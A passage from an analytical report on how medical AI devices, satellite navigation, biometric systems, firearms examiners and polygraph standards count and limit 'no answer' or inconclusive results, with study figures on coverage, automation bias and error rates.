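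Apple's app has two versions of "Inconclusive", and only one comes with advice to see a doctor. In Apple's study, 37 people with atrial fibrillation got an inconclusive result, 30 of them because of a poor recording. Going by the messages in the FDA's summary on Innolitics, those 30 would have been told that the reading was poor and that the app would save it. The message doesn't include advice to try again, though most people probably would.

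The version with advice tells users to wait for the result to repeat unless they feel unwell. That may be too relaxed for people who have already had atrial fibrillation. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* describes patients who used an Apple Watch to check themselves after a procedure to treat the condition. The watch left 342 of their first 1,093 submitted recordings unclassified and labeled 119 of those "high heart rate". Experts found that 68 of the 119 (57%) showed atrial fibrillation, meaning the patient had relapsed. The share would be much lower among ordinary users, because these patients all had a history of the condition and were more likely to send in worrying recordings.

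### Testing whether users understand

The FDA requires makers of consumer ECG software to test whether users can interpret the output and know when to seek care. Apple tested 50 people: 17 with atrial fibrillation, 17 younger adults without it and 16 people aged 65 or over without it. A critical failure meant that a user misunderstood the app's output or limits and so didn't seek care when the result called for it. The FDA's summary does not give the number of failures.

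In a test of Canvas Dx, primary care doctors looked up simulated patients and explained what each of the three outputs meant. They also described what they would do next, both when the output matched their impression of the child and when it didn't. All of them understood "No Result" correctly. The summary doesn't include what they said they would do after getting that output, which matters more to the child. The test covered only the doctors' part of the software, not the parents' app.

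IDx's usability testing focused on whether beginners could take good enough photographs. The beginners' training covered how to improve a picture after an "insufficient quality" result, but the published test did not track whether patients reached an eye doctor.

### The 58 autistic children with "No Result"

The FDA expected that "No Result" might lead to testing and referrals for these children "in a more expeditious manner". Its summary cites no evidence for this, and Cognoa's study could not have provided any, because the investigators hid the software's output from parents and doctors, so nobody could act on a "No Result". Under the protocol, the children also went to a specialist whatever the software returned, and the investigators stopped recording adverse events after that visit, so the study could not have detected a delay caused by "No Result" either.

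The best later evidence is the primary care study by Sohl and colleagues, in which 38 of 80 children got an indeterminate result. Eight of them were autistic and 30 were not. The children's own doctors settled every case without sending anyone to a specialist. Autistic children got their diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrollment, while nearby specialist centers had waits of 180 to 264 days for a first appointment.

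That fits the FDA's expectation, but the seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism without the software, and their training may explain most of the result. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without Canvas Dx. It also didn't report time to diagnosis separately for the children with indeterminate results. The median was 14 days and the average was 39, so some children waited much longer, and they may have included the eight autistic children without an answer. Four of the seven doctors said they were unlikely to recommend the software as a uniform substitute for further direct observation in indeterminate cases.

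A proper test would need a comparison group other than the children who got an answer, because they differ from those who didn't. Researchers could run the software on every child and randomly decide which doctors see the output. They would then compare the "No Result" children whose doctors saw it with those whose doctors did not, measuring the time to diagnosis and the share who never got a specialist evaluation. At the rates in Cognoa's study, each group would need about 730 children to include 100 autistic children with "No Result". A company could run a smaller trial that measured only referrals, since all the "No Result" children would count, not just the autistic ones.

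### An experiment on clinicians

Even a doctor who understands a no-answer output may make worse decisions after seeing it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them hospital physicians and about a quarter nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Selective prediction withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong. It is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's wrong output.

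The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients in the hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to determine the true causes.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, reading the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray before deciding what to treat. The first three cases had no AI. In the other six, an AI model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. Three of those six included at least one score that was probably misleading. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the probably misleading scores, but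 could still see the rest.

The researchers chose which scores to withhold by comparing them with the true diagnoses, which no real product could do. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, including a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the message gave no information about whether the patient had the condition before they could continue.

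The main results cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was withheld in the second group:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Misleading score shown | AI declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Misleading scores clearly reduced accuracy. When the AI declined instead, accuracy partly recovered, and the remaining gap from 62% could be due to chance. Declining removed all but one point of the increase in unneeded treatment, but none of the increase in missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treating, clinicians missed about 11 more after the AI declined than without any AI, a statistically significant difference.

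Diagnoses followed a similar pattern, with more missed conditions when the AI declined. Jabbour and colleagues had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome but emphasized treatment because it affects patients more directly. They point out that in acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia could easily treat the heart failure without looking further into pneumonia.

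Experience with such tools might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them in practice, and by only two among those who had. But the experienced group was small, and its members were older and more likely to be physicians, so the difference may have another cause.

The study was an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could account for some of the later errors. The effect may also be smaller for IDx-DR or Canvas Dx, which give one result per patient, with no other scores on the screen to distract the doctor. In an earlier experiment on wildlife images, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and declining did reduce the harm from wrong AI answers.

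Still, the result undermines a common way to estimate how a person and an AI system would perform together, which is to take the person's decisions without AI and apply them to the cases the system declines. Pedemonte and colleagues' mammogram simulation similarly reused radiologists' past verdicts. If the message itself changes people's decisions, such estimates will be wrong, and here they would have predicted too few missed treatments.

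### Who goes unanswered

In the German hospital study by Hunfeld and colleagues, most of the patients who got no answer were older, which is more troubling than an even spread across patients would be. Cataracts are probably one reason. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 61% of the 18 patients whose records noted a cataract obscuring the right eye, compared with 26% of all patients. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* found six studies in which cataracts or similar clouding made images harder to use.

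The choice of camera also matters. Staff in the German study could not get a full set of pictures from 40% of the 47 patients they photographed with a Zeiss camera, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The FDA authorized IDx-DR for use with only one camera, the Topcon model that the German hospital also used.

Smartwatches show a similar pattern with age. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* (Campo, Elie and colleagues, 2022) tested a Withings watch on 262 patients in Paris. The odds of an inconclusive result were about four times as high for people over 65, though the estimate is imprecise. The watch gave a definite answer to 109 of 113 people with a normal rhythm, but only 80 of 100 with atrial fibrillation. It correctly identified atrial fibrillation in 77 of those 80, a sensitivity of 96%. If the 20 patients without a definite answer are counted as missed, sensitivity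 falls to 77%. The patients with atrial fibrillation were also 12 years older on average, so the effects of age and disease are hard to separate.

The brand of smartwatch may determine whether a person gets an answer. According to the meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, Apple's algorithm stops classifying above 150 beats per minute, Samsung's above 120 and Withings's above 100. Someone in atrial fibrillation at 130 beats per minute could therefore get a result from an Apple watch but nothing useful from a Samsung or Withings watch. Even so, Apple's watches had the highest rate of inconclusive results (20%, compared with 16% for Withings and 14% for the other brands), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

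The evidence on race and skin color is more reassuring, but thin. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study of a newer eye-screening system, found no significant differences in coverage or accuracy by race, ethnicity or sex. Sohl and colleagues found no significant differences by race, sex, age or family income in how often Canvas Dx answered, but their sample of 80 children was too small to rule out a substantial gap. The Paris study included only 23 Black patients, three of whom had atrial fibrillation.

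Many people with disabilities are missing from these figures. Cognoa excluded children who were deaf or blind, had an impairment affecting their hands, or had a history of epilepsy. The product's labeling warns that results may be unreliable for such children. The Paris study excluded people who were physically unable to wear a watch on the wrist. Because these people were never eligible, they don't count as unanswered. A regulator who looks only at coverage among eligible patients won't see that a device offers nothing to the people excluded.

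### Equal accuracy, unequal coverage

A company can check its accuracy separately for each group and still miss these gaps. Suppose a screening program tests 200 younger and 200 older people who have a disease. The software gives an answer for 190 of the younger people and detects the disease in 171. It gives an answer for 130 of the older people and detects the disease in 117. Its sensitivity on answered cases is 90% for both groups, so a standard fairness table would show no difference between them. But the software has detected the disease in 86% of all the younger people and only 59% of the older ones.

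The original IDx-DR study may contain a real example. According to the FDA's summary on Innolitics, lens status (the condition of the eye's natural or artificial lens) had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity, but it differed significantly between the 73 people missing from the accuracy analysis and the rest. The summary doesn't give the direction of the difference, and about half of the 73 were missing because the reference grading had failed. Still, testing whether lens status affected accuracy could not have detected a problem that kept people out of the accuracy analysis.

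*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that letting a machine learning model decline cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves. Declining worked better for models that were equally accurate across groups when they answered everything. Comparing accuracy across groups is a useful test for developers, but it covers only the cases a model answers. The paper leaves fairness in how often each group gets an answer to future research.

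A coverage gap matters more when the people who get no answer are sick. In the original IDx-DR study, people who got no answer were about as likely to have retinopathy as everyone else. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, examined the records of 799 people with unreadable images who had a full eye exam within a year. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients. The rate could be different among people who never had the exam.

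The same people can repeatedly get no answer. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people, with an average age of 72, whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy and 10% had some. The other 28% had unreadable photographs again, and sending them for another photograph achieves little.

### Is declining a safe default?

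Many developers and doctors regard declining as the safe choice, because a wrong negative can end the search for a disease while a missing answer leaves the question open. The experiment on clinicians supports part of this argument. Clinicians gave far fewer unneeded treatments when the AI declined than when it showed a misleading score, and they missed about the same number of needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues still argue against using declining as a default safety mechanism, because clinicians missed fewer treatments when they had no AI.

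A regulator deciding whether to let a new product onto the market is right to compare it with no AI. By that standard, whether declining is safe depends partly on things outside the software. In Missouri, the median wait for a young child's first appointment at an autism center rose from 143 days in fiscal year 2022 to 217 in 2023, according to figures that Sohl and colleagues cite. A family referred after a "No Result" would therefore have waited about ten weeks longer in the second year, though the software was no less accurate. A family that joined the waiting list before trying the software would lose no time by getting no answer, so doctors who expect to refer the child in that case could add the child to the list first.

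Some patients don't follow up on a referral. In the randomized trial *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 16 of 25 young people with a positive AI result (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months, compared with 22% of the control group. Nobody knows which group unanswered patients resemble more, but "we couldn't read your photograph" is surely less alarming than "you may have eye disease". IDx-DR gave no answer to ten people with retinopathy in its main study. If clinics referred all ten, about six would reach an eye doctor at the higher rate and about two at the lower one, so the referral rule is generous in counting all ten as found.

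A no-answer output is more useful if it shows whether the case needs more information or a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three language models on 50 synthetic patients, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of each patient's information. At each of these four stages, a model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action, so the next step often depended on which model was used.

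For Qwen, the only model tested with and without the extra option, the option prevented some wrong diagnoses but also lost some right ones. Qwen also returned a request for more information in half of the cases where it already had everything. In a clinic, that would mean repeat tests with no prospect of an answer. The IDx-DR trial avoided this by limiting the number of attempts.

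## How certifiers outside medicine treat missing answers

Outside medicine, a satellite receiver may stop guiding a pilot in the middle of a landing approach, a passport gate may fail to read a traveler's face, or a firearms examiner may study a bullet and report "inconclusive". The people who set standards in these fields have chosen quite different rules for counting such outcomes.

### Satellite navigation for aircraft

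International aviation rules set separate limits for losing satellite guidance and for undetected errors in the position it gives. A pilot who loses guidance while descending through cloud can usually climb away and try again or switch to another instrument, but following a wrong position without knowing it could be fatal.

ICAO's *Annex 10, Aeronautical Telecommunications* (2018), a set of standards from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the limits for four properties. Accuracy is the bound on position error that holds 95% of the time. Integrity means that the system gives a warning within a set time whenever the position is off by more than a set distance (the alert limit). Continuity means that guidance keeps working once the pilot has begun an operation such as an approach. Availability is the share of time the system is fit to use.

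The table gives the limits for three kinds of flying. A non-precision approach has only horizontal guidance, while a Category I approach also has vertical guidance.

| Requirement | En route | Non-precision approach | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% of the time) | 3.7 km | 220 m | 16 m horizontally, 4 to 6 m vertically |
| Alert limit | 3.7 or 7.4 km, depending on the area | 556 m | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically |
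| Time to alert | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Integrity: highest risk of an undetected misleading position | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity: highest risk of losing guidance | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 8 in 1 million per 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% |

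These figures come from the seventh edition, as amended in 2020. ICAO has since published an eighth, so some of them may have changed.

A receiver never knows its true error, so it calculates an upper bound on it, which engineers call the protection level. A typical receiver that uses correction signals works like this:

1. It measures its distance from each satellite in view and applies corrections broadcast by a ground station or an additional satellite. The broadcast also carries integrity data, which show how far off each corrected distance might be.
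2. It adds its own estimate of local errors, such as reflections and electronic noise.
3. It combines all these errors with the layout of the satellites in the sky to estimate the likely error in the aircraft's position. Satellites bunched together give a worse position than satellites spread out.
4. It multiplies the likely error by a safety factor to get the bound. If errors follow a normal curve, a bound of 5.33 standard deviations leaves about one chance in ten million that the true error is larger.
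5. It compares the bound with the alert limit for the current operation. If the bound is larger, the receiver raises a warning flag and the guidance disappears from the pilot's display.

If the vertical alert limit is 35 meters and the receiver estimates a standard deviation of 2 meters, the error bound is about 11 meters and guidance continues. If the receiver then loses two satellites and the standard deviation rises to 7 meters, the bound becomes 37 meters, which exceeds the limit, and guidance stops. This counts as an interruption even if the true error at that moment is only one meter.

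An interruption in guidance during the approach counts against continuity. If the error bound is too large before the approach begins, the pilot can't start it, and the lost time counts against availability. A designer who doubled the safety factor would reduce the risk of a misleading position, but the system would withhold guidance more often and could fail its continuity and availability requirements. The goals for Canvas Dx included no similar limit on missing answers.

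ICAO permits a much higher risk of losing guidance than of receiving a misleading position undetected. An approach that lasts two and a half minutes contains ten 15-second periods, so the permitted risk of losing guidance adds up to about 80 in a million, which is 400 times the permitted risk of an undetected misleading position.

The integrity limit applies "in any approach", whereas the continuity limit for these approaches is an average over time. A system therefore seems unable to meet the integrity limit by averaging one dangerous approach, such as one flown during a solar storm, with thousands of easy ones. In medicine, easy patients can offset a device's poor results on hard ones when its maker pools both groups into one sensitivity figure.

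The availability requirement ranges from 99%, which allows 88 hours out of service a year, to 99.999%, which allows about five minutes. ICAO says the right value depends on the traffic, the weather, how long outages last, whether the area has radar and which other navigation aids a pilot could use. It considers a system with 99% availability practical, but not good enough to replace the other aids. For en route flight, the top of the range is enough for satellites to be the only aid. The required coverage therefore rises as the fallback gets worse. The FDA came close to this reasoning when it accepted low coverage from Canvas Dx as an aid to a doctor, but it never set a numerical requirement on that basis.

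One weakness of aviation's limits is that nobody can check the integrity figure by trial. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below two in ten million would take about 15 million approaches without a failure. Engineers rely instead on models of what can go wrong with the satellites, the atmosphere and the receiver, and the figure is only as trustworthy as those models. Missing answers are far easier to count, in both aviation and medicine.

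### Biometric systems

A fingerprint reader or face recognition system can fail to answer at two stages. It may be unable to create a stored reference when a person first registers, or to get a usable sample when the person comes back. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard, defines a failure rate for each stage.

The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of registrations in which the system fails to create and store a reference. The failure-to-acquire rate is the share of later attempts that produce nothing suitable for comparison, because the camera failed, the software found no features to extract or the sample failed the quality check.

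If someone cannot present the required biometric characteristic, for example because they have no usable fingerprints, testers must count that person as a failure to enrol. By contrast, the Canvas Dx and Paris smartwatch studies excluded people with certain disabilities, so these people did not lower the products' coverage.

The standard also has different names for answered-case and all-case error rates, where medicine uses "sensitivity" for both. The false *non-match* rate is the share of completed comparisons in which the system wrongly decides that two samples from the same person differ. It leaves out failures to acquire. The false *reject* rate is the share of genuine users the system turns away for any reason, so it includes them. For a system that allows a single attempt,

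false reject rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNM,

where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate and FNM the false non-match rate. With FTE for the failure-to-enrol rate, the generalized false reject rate adds the people who never managed to register:

generalized false reject rate = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FTA + (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × FNM.

The formula follows a genuine user through the system. The user may fail to register, or register and then fail to give a usable sample, or do both and still not match. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

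share of genuine users accepted = (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FNM).

This is the same relationship as all-case sensitivity = coverage × answered-case sensitivity, with coverage split into two stages.

Missing answers have the opposite effect on false acceptances. An impostor whose face the camera can't read doesn't get in, so failures reduce the rate. With FM for the false match rate, the share of completed comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match,

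generalized false accept rate = FM × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FTE).

This version is for tests on an existing collection of samples. In a live test that compares every participant with every other, both people in a pair must have registered, so the last factor is squared.

Here are two invented systems, one with a strict quality check at registration and one with a lenient check.

| Measure | Strict check | Lenient check |
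|---|---|---|
| Failure to enrol | 8% | 3% |
| Failure to acquire | 5% | 5% |
| False non-match rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| False match rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Generalized false reject rate** | **13.0%** | **9.7%** |
| **Generalized false accept rate** | **0.087%** | **0.092%** |

A brochure that gave only the false non-match rate would make the strict system look four times as good, even though it turns away more genuine users. ISO/IEC warn that stricter quality requirements raise the failure-to-enrol rate while improving the comparisons that remain. Testers must therefore report the enrolment policy, the quality thresholds and the number of attempts allowed. They must also calculate the failure-to-acquire, false match and false non-match rates at the same quality setting, so a vendor can't take its error rate from a strict setting and its coverage from a lenient one.

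When users can try again, multiplying the rates for single attempts can give a badly wrong answer, because a worn fingertip that fails once will probably fail again. For systems that allow several attempts, the standard requires testers to measure performance directly. The eye-screening trials likewise had to measure the effect of retries and eye drops.

Tests on stored photographs avoid camera problems, but an algorithm may still reject a picture as too poor to process. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large tests of face recognition algorithms, has handled this in its one-to-one tests by assigning a low similarity score to any comparison that involves such a picture. The failure then counts as a non-match, which raises the algorithm's false non-match rate and can slightly lower its false match rate. The generalized formulas have the same effect, but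 NIST keeps the ordinary names for these rates.

Treating no answer as a rejection makes sense for a locked door, because the door stays locked. If the camera can't read an honest employee's face, the employee is locked out, but no one else is harmed. The same convention has a different effect when police search a crowd for people on a watch list. ISO/IEC describe a typical rule for such searches, which treats a failure to acquire as a completed search that found no candidate. A wanted person whose face the camera can't read therefore walks past, and the harm falls on the public.

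The standard allows other ways of combining the failures as long as testers report which one they used. It sets no pass mark for either generalized rate, because its purpose is to make tests comparable. Each buyer or regulator has to decide how many genuine users a system may turn away.

### Inconclusive findings about firearms

Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. American examiners mostly choose between "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (a different gun) and three grades of "inconclusive". Researchers have argued for years about how to count the inconclusive results.

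The best-known recent data come from an FBI project, reported by Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. In the study, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that made the comparisons difficult, and not every questioned item had a match. The bullet results below exclude 73 comparisons that examiners called unsuitable or did not record properly.

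| Examiner's conclusion | Same gun | Different guns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 | 1,096 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 | 2,149 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 | 1,002 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 | 4,247 |

The examiners gave a definite answer for only about half of the bullets, and the error rate depends almost entirely on how the other half are counted.

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Error rate, same gun | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, all bullets |
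|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total as non-errors | 2.9% (41/1,405) | 0.7% (20/2,842) | 1.4% |
| Leave them out | 3.7% (41/1,117) | 2.0% (20/981) | 2.9% |
| Count them as eliminations | 23.4% (329/1,405) | 0.7% (20/2,842) | 8.2% |
| Count them as errors | 23.4% (329/1,405) | 66.2% (1,881/2,842) | 52.0% |

For cartridge cases, the overall error rate is 1.2% if inconclusive results stay in the total but don't count as errors, 2.1% if they are left out, and 42.9% if they count as errors. Monson and colleagues' headline error rates for bullets, 2.87% and 0.66%, are slightly below those in the table's top row because they come from a statistical model in which some examiners err more than others.

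In medicine, leaving out unanswered cases usually makes results look better, because the alternative is to count them as errors. In firearms research, leaving them out raises the error rate, because the usual practice is to keep inconclusive results in the denominator as non-errors. Under that rule, an examiner who called every bullet inconclusive would have a perfect record. About 80% of the examiners made no errors on bullets, and for some of them this may be partly because they were cautious.

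### The dispute over "inconclusive"

Monson and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that an inconclusive finding can't be false because the examiner makes no claim about the gun. Fired bullets often have too few marks to support a conclusion, for example because of damage or corrosion, and an examiner who says so is doing the job properly. They also argue that combining inconclusive results with false positives would be misleading, because a false positive can help convict an innocent person, while an inconclusive finding doesn't implicate anyone.

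The last point is sound, and nobody should call the 66.2% in the table a false positive rate. But a juror who takes the 0.7% rate to mean that examiners get the other 99.3% right would overestimate their accuracy. Monson and colleagues also report that examiners correctly eliminated only 33.8% of the bullets from different guns.

In a similar argument over handwriting, Kukucka objected that a study had effectively counted inconclusive decisions as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that such decisions do not count as errors in the false positive and false negative rates, but do not count as correct in the true positive and true negative rates either. Both sides have a point. Keeping inconclusive decisions in the denominator lowers the error rates, as correct answers would, but it also lowers the rates of correct answers, as errors would. A reader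 therefore needs both sets of rates to avoid a distorted picture.

The critics' stronger argument is that each examiner decides where "inconclusive" begins. *A call for open science in forensics* points out that well over 40% of the comparisons in the FBI project were inconclusive, and objects that examiners' personal thresholds directly affect the measured accuracy. This is the same problem as the movable cut-off, except that nobody can inspect a threshold in an examiner's head. *The Neglected Error* (2024) adds that calling a bullet inconclusive instead of eliminating it could arbitrarily lower the false negative rate, and cites Scurich's view that an inconclusive response should not be "a pass".

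Some of these decisions may reflect laboratory policy rather than doubt. About 7% of the examiners worked in laboratories that do not allow elimination based on microscopic marks. The study let them follow that policy, so they may have reported "inconclusive" even when they could see that the marks differed. Such answers resemble an AI system's refusal on policy grounds.

One proposed compromise would count an inconclusive finding as an error only if the bullet carried enough information for a conclusion. A panel of experts could judge whether it did, but panels disagree and can be wrong. Monson and colleagues describe a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

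PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, took a different position in its 2016 report on forensic science, basing error rates only on conclusive examinations. The argument is that an examiner who testifies against a defendant has normally reached a conclusion, so the jury needs the error rate for conclusions. In an FBI fingerprint study, examiners reached a conclusion on 3,628 pairs of prints from different fingers and wrongly matched six, or one in 604. PCAST gave the rate including inconclusive examinations, one in 681, in a footnote. The choice made a larger difference in a Miami-Dade police study, where the false positive rate was 4.2% for conclusive examinations and 3.0% for all examinations.

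PCAST's rule prevents inconclusive findings from lowering an examiner's error rate, but it doesn't penalize an examiner for making very few decisions. The goals for Canvas Dx have the same gap.

The Department of Justice later published a statement accusing PCAST of "fundamentally erroneous claims". The department disputed PCAST's claim that only black-box studies of its preferred design can establish error rates. A black-box study gives examiners samples with known answers and records their conclusions, but not how they reached them. This objection concerns how to test examiners more than how to score them. The department also noted that several courts had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners may say about the source of a bullet.

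Other courts have hardly looked at error rates, so the choice of counting rule makes no difference there. Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparisons for nearly a century, largely on the examiners' own word, according to the abstract of an article by the legal scholar Sara Gordon, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

### Reporting the whole table

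The most useful proposal comes from Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), NIST scientists writing in their own names and not for the institute. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, they review eight earlier articles that together propose almost every possible treatment of inconclusive findings. They conclude that no pair of error rates can describe a method with three possible outcomes. They recommend that laboratories publish a table of six numbers, showing how often each conclusion occurs for items from the same source and for items from different sources. Simel and colleagues had recommended the same table for medical tests in 1987.

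Invented methods illustrate the problem. One reports "inconclusive" for everything and another is always right, yet both have an error rate of zero. In a subtler pair, both methods wrongly identify 1% of items from different sources and wrongly exclude 1% of items from the same source.

| Result | Method 3, same source | Method 3, different sources | Method 4, same source | Method 4, different sources |
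|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 89% | 1% | 59% | 1% |
| Inconclusive | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Exclusion | 1% | 59% | 1% | 89% |

With method 3, an inconclusive result is four times as common for items from different sources as for items from the same source, so it favors the suspect. With method 4 the ratio is reversed, so an inconclusive result favors the prosecution. A lawyer could not tell from the error rates alone which side the result favors.

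Real inconclusive findings also carry information. In the FBI project, examiners were unsure about 65% of the bullets from different guns and 20% of those from the same gun, so an inconclusive finding was about three times as likely if the guns differed. The three grades of inconclusive finding are more informative. The grade closest to an identification was about equally common in both groups of bullets (9.0% and 9.4%). The grade closest to an elimination occurred for 2.6% of bullets from the same gun and 26.2% of those from different guns, so it is fairly strong evidence in the suspect's favor.

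Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found the same general pattern in a separate study, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. They advise prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defense. A rule that ignores these results would hide this evidence, as would one that counts them all as errors.

Swofford and colleagues also distinguish whether a finding is correct from whether it is appropriate, two questions that people in the dispute tend to confuse. They argue that an inconclusive finding can't be correct or incorrect, but is appropriate if the examiner followed the laboratory's written method. If the method requires a set number of matching features for an identification and the bullet has them, "inconclusive" is an inappropriate result. This is a promising way to constrain examiners' thresholds, but it only works where a laboratory has written detailed criteria. Swofford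 and colleagues also say that a method becomes less useful, and less likely to be acceptable, as it produces more inconclusive findings, but they don't say how many are too many.

### The polygraph rules

The American Polygraph Association's *APA Standards of Practice* (2023) sets a minimum accuracy for polygraph techniques and limits how many of their results can be inconclusive. A technique must meet both requirements in at least two published studies, an original and a replication.

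| Use of the technique | Minimum accuracy, inconclusive results excluded | Maximum share inconclusive | Lowest all-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Paired testing of people who dispute a fact | 86% | 20% | 69% |
| Investigation | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Screening, with no known incident | Significantly better than chance | None | None |

The last column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that truthful and deceptive people get inconclusive results equally often. Without the cap, a technique that met the accuracy floor could qualify for use in court even if it gave an answer to only one person in ten.

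The volunteer examiners in the FBI project would meet this test's accuracy requirement but exceed its cap on inconclusive results. When they reached a conclusion about bullets, they were right 96% of the time if the same gun had fired them and 98% if different guns had, well above the required 90%. But 51% of their results were inconclusive, two and a half times the cap. Canvas Dx, which gave no result for 68% of children, would exceed the cap by even more.

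The rule has some gaps. The cap applies to the studies that validate a technique, not to examiners in the field, who may also suspend judgment when outside information reduces their confidence. It mentions only "inconclusive" results, although examiners can also decline to answer by giving "No Opinion". And it applies to the combined results for everyone tested, so a technique could meet it while leaving far more truthful people than liars without an answer.

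The association represents the examiners, so it isn't an independent regulator, and many scientists doubt that lie detection is as accurate as the supporting studies suggest. The form of the rule can still be good, because it fits on one line, anyone can check a study against it, and a developer can't reach the minimum accuracy simply by declining the hard cases.

The cap does not cover screening tests, such as a polygraph taken for a job, and the accuracy requirement for them is much weaker. The association relies instead on "successive hurdles", meaning that a person whose screening test is not favorably resolved should get additional testing with a validated method. An inconclusive result would presumably lead to the same follow-up, much like IDx-DR's instruction to retest or refer.

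### Who bears the cost

| Field | Wrong answers | Missing answers | Who bears the cost of a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Own limit (integrity) | Own limits (continuity and availability) | Airlines and passengers, through delays and diversions |
| Biometric access control | Combined with missing answers in the generalized rates, no limit | Combined, no limit | The person turned away |
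| Firearms comparison | Rate reported, no agreed limit | No agreed count or limit | The side that the true answer would have helped |
| Polygraph, except screening | Accuracy floor | Cap of 20% | The person tested and the investigators |

Certifiers seem to set rules more easily when everyone knows what happens after a missing answer. A pilot who loses guidance has a published procedure to follow, so ICAO can judge how often losing guidance is tolerable and set stricter limits where the alternatives are poor. When a fingerprint reader can't read a print, the door stays shut, so testers can count the failure as a rejection without much argument.

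When an examiner finds a bullet inconclusive, detectives may look for other evidence, drop the suspect or carry on as before. The prosecution loses an identification if the bullet came from the suspect's gun; otherwise, an innocent suspect loses an elimination that might have ended the case. The second situation was far more common in the FBI project, where 87% of the inconclusive bullets came from different guns, partly because two thirds of all the bullets did. An innocent suspect is still much better off with an inconclusive finding than with a false identification, so forcing examiners to decide could easily make things worse.

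People harmed by missing answers often have no say in the rules on them. Airlines lose money when guidance is lost, and they can press manufacturers and regulators for better equipment. An employee with worn fingertips has much less influence over the company that chose the fingerprint reader, and a suspect has none over a laboratory's policy on eliminations. Commercial pressure is therefore unlikely to keep missing answers down in biometrics and forensics, which strengthens the case for a published limit in those fields.

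## How rules and benchmarks for general AI treat declining to answer

The polygraph association limits how often a technique may give inconclusive results. The main rules on general AI set no such limit and don't require developers to report coverage. The people who write tests for language models, the technology behind chatbots, have gone further, mainly by changing the penalty for wrong answers.

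### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* that clinical AI may fall into that group as well as under the Medical Devices Regulation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or ignore their output.

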